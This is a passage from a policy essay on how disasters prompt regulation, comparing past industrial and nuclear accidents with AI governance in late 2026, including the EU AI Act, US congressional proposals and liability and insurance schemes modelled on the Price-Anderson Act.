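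A disaster seems more likely to bring regulation when lawmakers already have a proposal. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and by the following June Congress had passed a law requiring companies to test new drugs for safety. Supporters had introduced the first version of the bill in 1933. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis opens a "policy window" for people who already have a proposal. On this view, the proposals lawmakers have ready matter as much as the death toll.

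### How a disaster can lead to bad rules

The cause of a disaster may remain in dispute, which could weaken the case for regulation. Union Carbide blamed the Bhopal disaster on sabotage by an angry worker, a theory that helped the company because it implied that plants didn't need new safety rules. The cause of an AI accident would be even easier to dispute, since the developer could blame the plant's operator, who could in turn blame the model. If officials suspected a foreign attack, they might respond by developing AI faster, much as the United States stepped up its scientific research after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

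Blaming one operator can also end an inquiry too early. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the woman in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment. A Soviet court convicted six people over Chernobyl, but Soviet engineers still changed the control rods in their other reactors, which limited the harm of blaming individuals. An AI supplier that blamed a careless customer might be slower to correct a model that hundreds of other plants were using.

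Rules also tend to address the last accident. OSHA's process-safety rule relies on a list of chemicals, and ammonium nitrate is not on it. In 2013 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killing 15 people. After an AI disaster at a waterworks, lawmakers might likewise write detailed rules for dosing pumps and ignore maintenance software. A rule can also create a new hazard. Airlines fitted locked cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to keep his captain out while he crashed the aircraft, killing everyone on board.

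Finally, the public may turn against the whole technology. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. Three Mile Island had less effect on reactor building than people often assume, because American utilities were already cancelling orders as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident.

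Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more. The estimate depends on what would have replaced the coal if the reactors had stayed open. If it is roughly right, each year of Germany's response caused as many deaths as the minimum for an accident to count as comparable with Bhopal.

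### Do small shocks help?

Some people hope that a series of small failures will bring regulation without the deaths a disaster would cause, but such failures could make regulation less likely if people get used to them. Parks (2026), in *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain 'resilient'*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the November outages by telling Americans to expect more. That may be honest advice, but people who regard outages as unavoidable are unlikely to demand a law against them.

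Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In a 2008 study, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked volunteers to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm was possible. Those who knew that earlier rovers had survived such weather by luck were more willing to take the risk. A near miss seems to work as a warning only if people notice how close it came to disaster.

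The summer's break-ins by AI agents drew attention, although they injured nobody. In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The same month 23 states asked Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Yet ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported little urgency in Washington, even though company leaders were asking for rules. The summer did bring a voluntary agreement at the White House. Five months is too short to conclude that small shocks don't lead to regulation, since even the right-to-know act came 22 months after Bhopal.

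### AI law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, build in logging and human oversight, and report serious incidents. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. That argument is reasonable, but the delay leaves waterworks and grids without these protections for another 16 months.

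The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include chemical plants. The act could still cover an AI safety component in a pressure vessel under a separate provision, with duties starting in August 2028. A disaster like Bhopal could therefore happen at a plant whose AI was largely outside the act, though other European laws on chemical hazards would still apply.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire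 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

The accord resembles INPO, since both rely on an industry agreeing to outside inspection. But the NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO, and no agency has comparable power over an AI company that ignores its auditor. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. The accord covers only AI developers, so it places no duty on a factory owner who connects a model to a cooling system.

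### Washington after the November outages

Politicians disagreed about what the outages meant. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who is due to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, called them a wake-up call about the speed of AI, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw "zero evidence" that they were related (both reported in Gatz, 2026, *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was closer to Warner, blaming new technology running on top of very old computer systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

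Senator Mark Warner used the outages to promote a bill that would require safety tests for advanced AI, cybersecurity standards and reports of serious incidents, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). He also wants companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*, 2026). Warner had already unveiled a package of AI bills in July (PYMNTS, *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk*, 2026). Kingdon would expect a politician to use a policy window this way, to promote proposals prepared before it opened.

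On 19 November three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The outline includes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The act would let states adopt stricter rules. A new AI safety caucus started the same day with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. Its founders cited the summer's break-ins as examples of the danger (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

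Other responses were narrower. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked for Congress to be briefed. *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, pressed Clayton to use AI for defence and to regulate autonomous agents. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wanted banks to explain themselves and compensate customers. In *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to Reports of Technical Disruptions* (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026), she accuses the Trump administration of cutting back bank supervision. According to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), regulators were already increasing their scrutiny of AI in October, before the outages.

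Much of this regulation would not address the causes. Safety tests for advanced models would not have stopped a technician from forcing through a faulty router installation, or caught Microsoft's dormant bug. The bill described in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) fits best, because investigators could establish the cause of an accident before anyone writes a rule. The new board would need more protection than the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the Trump administration dismissed in January 2025. Companies would also have less reason to hide what happened if the board's conclusions, like those of the Chemical Safety Board, could not be used in lawsuits for damages.

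None of these proposals had become law by early December. The midterm elections, which gave Warner his new position, may improve their chances of passing more than the outages did.

### Liability and insurance before an accident

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has thought of the hazard. The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A business worth $10 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion accident as in a $100 billion one. Compulsory insurance can restore part of the incentive, because insurers can inspect plants and charge more to cover dangerous ones.

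The United States has used this approach for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A government study that year put the property damage from a severe reactor accident at up to $7 billion, but insurers would cover only $60 million. Companies were unwilling to build reactors on those terms. Congress therefore added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million.

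In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool funded by the operators. Each site now has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With about 95 reactors, the money available in billions of dollars is

0.5 + 95 × 0.166 ≈ 16.3

The operators owe nothing beyond about $16 billion, and Congress promises only to consider further help. An accident costing $100 billion, the minimum to count as comparable with Chernobyl, would leave about $84 billion unfunded.

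The scheme has been seriously tested only once, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers began giving money to evacuated families within days, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. In the worst accidents, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove anyone was careless. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not severe enough for this rule to apply.

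### Should AI have a similar scheme?

Cristian Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that developers of the most advanced AI models should be liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and should have to carry insurance. The scheme would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes. This would give developers a reason to study near misses before a disaster, and insurers a reason to work out how one might happen. A shared insurance pool would also give each company a reason to find out how careful its rivals were, because it would have to pay for their accidents. Nuclear operators already have this incentive, and their insurers use ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

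The liability cap is harder to defend. It is a subsidy, because the public bears the losses above it, and nobody knows how large it is. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, while the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had earlier estimated roughly $22 million. In 1957 Congress could argue that nobody would build reactors without a cap, but AI companies are already building their systems without one.

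A pool would also work less well with so few members. If the six companies in the White House accord had to match the nuclear pool, each would owe about $2.7 billion. To cover a $100 billion accident, each would owe nearly $17 billion. One faulty model could also cause accidents at many customers at once, whereas a reactor accident usually happens at one site. Insurers are already worried about this, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

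The hardest question is who should pay. Price-Anderson makes reactor operators pay and protects their suppliers. Applied to AI, that rule would make the chemical plant's owner pay and exempt the developer, although the owner cannot inspect the model. Making the developer pay for everything would be no better, because only the owner could have known that the second chiller mattered. A 2010 Indian law, prompted partly by Bhopal, was a compromise that let nuclear operators recover money from suppliers of faulty equipment. Foreign reactor makers mostly stayed out of India, and Parliament dropped the provision in December 2025. AI developers would find it harder to avoid every country with such a law, so splitting the cost between the owner and the developer seems the better choice.

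From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Its maker is liable if a defect injures someone, even if the maker was not careless, and a court can presume the defect when the technology makes it too hard to prove. The directive does not require insurance, so the victims of a large accident could win their case against a small developer that has no money to pay them.
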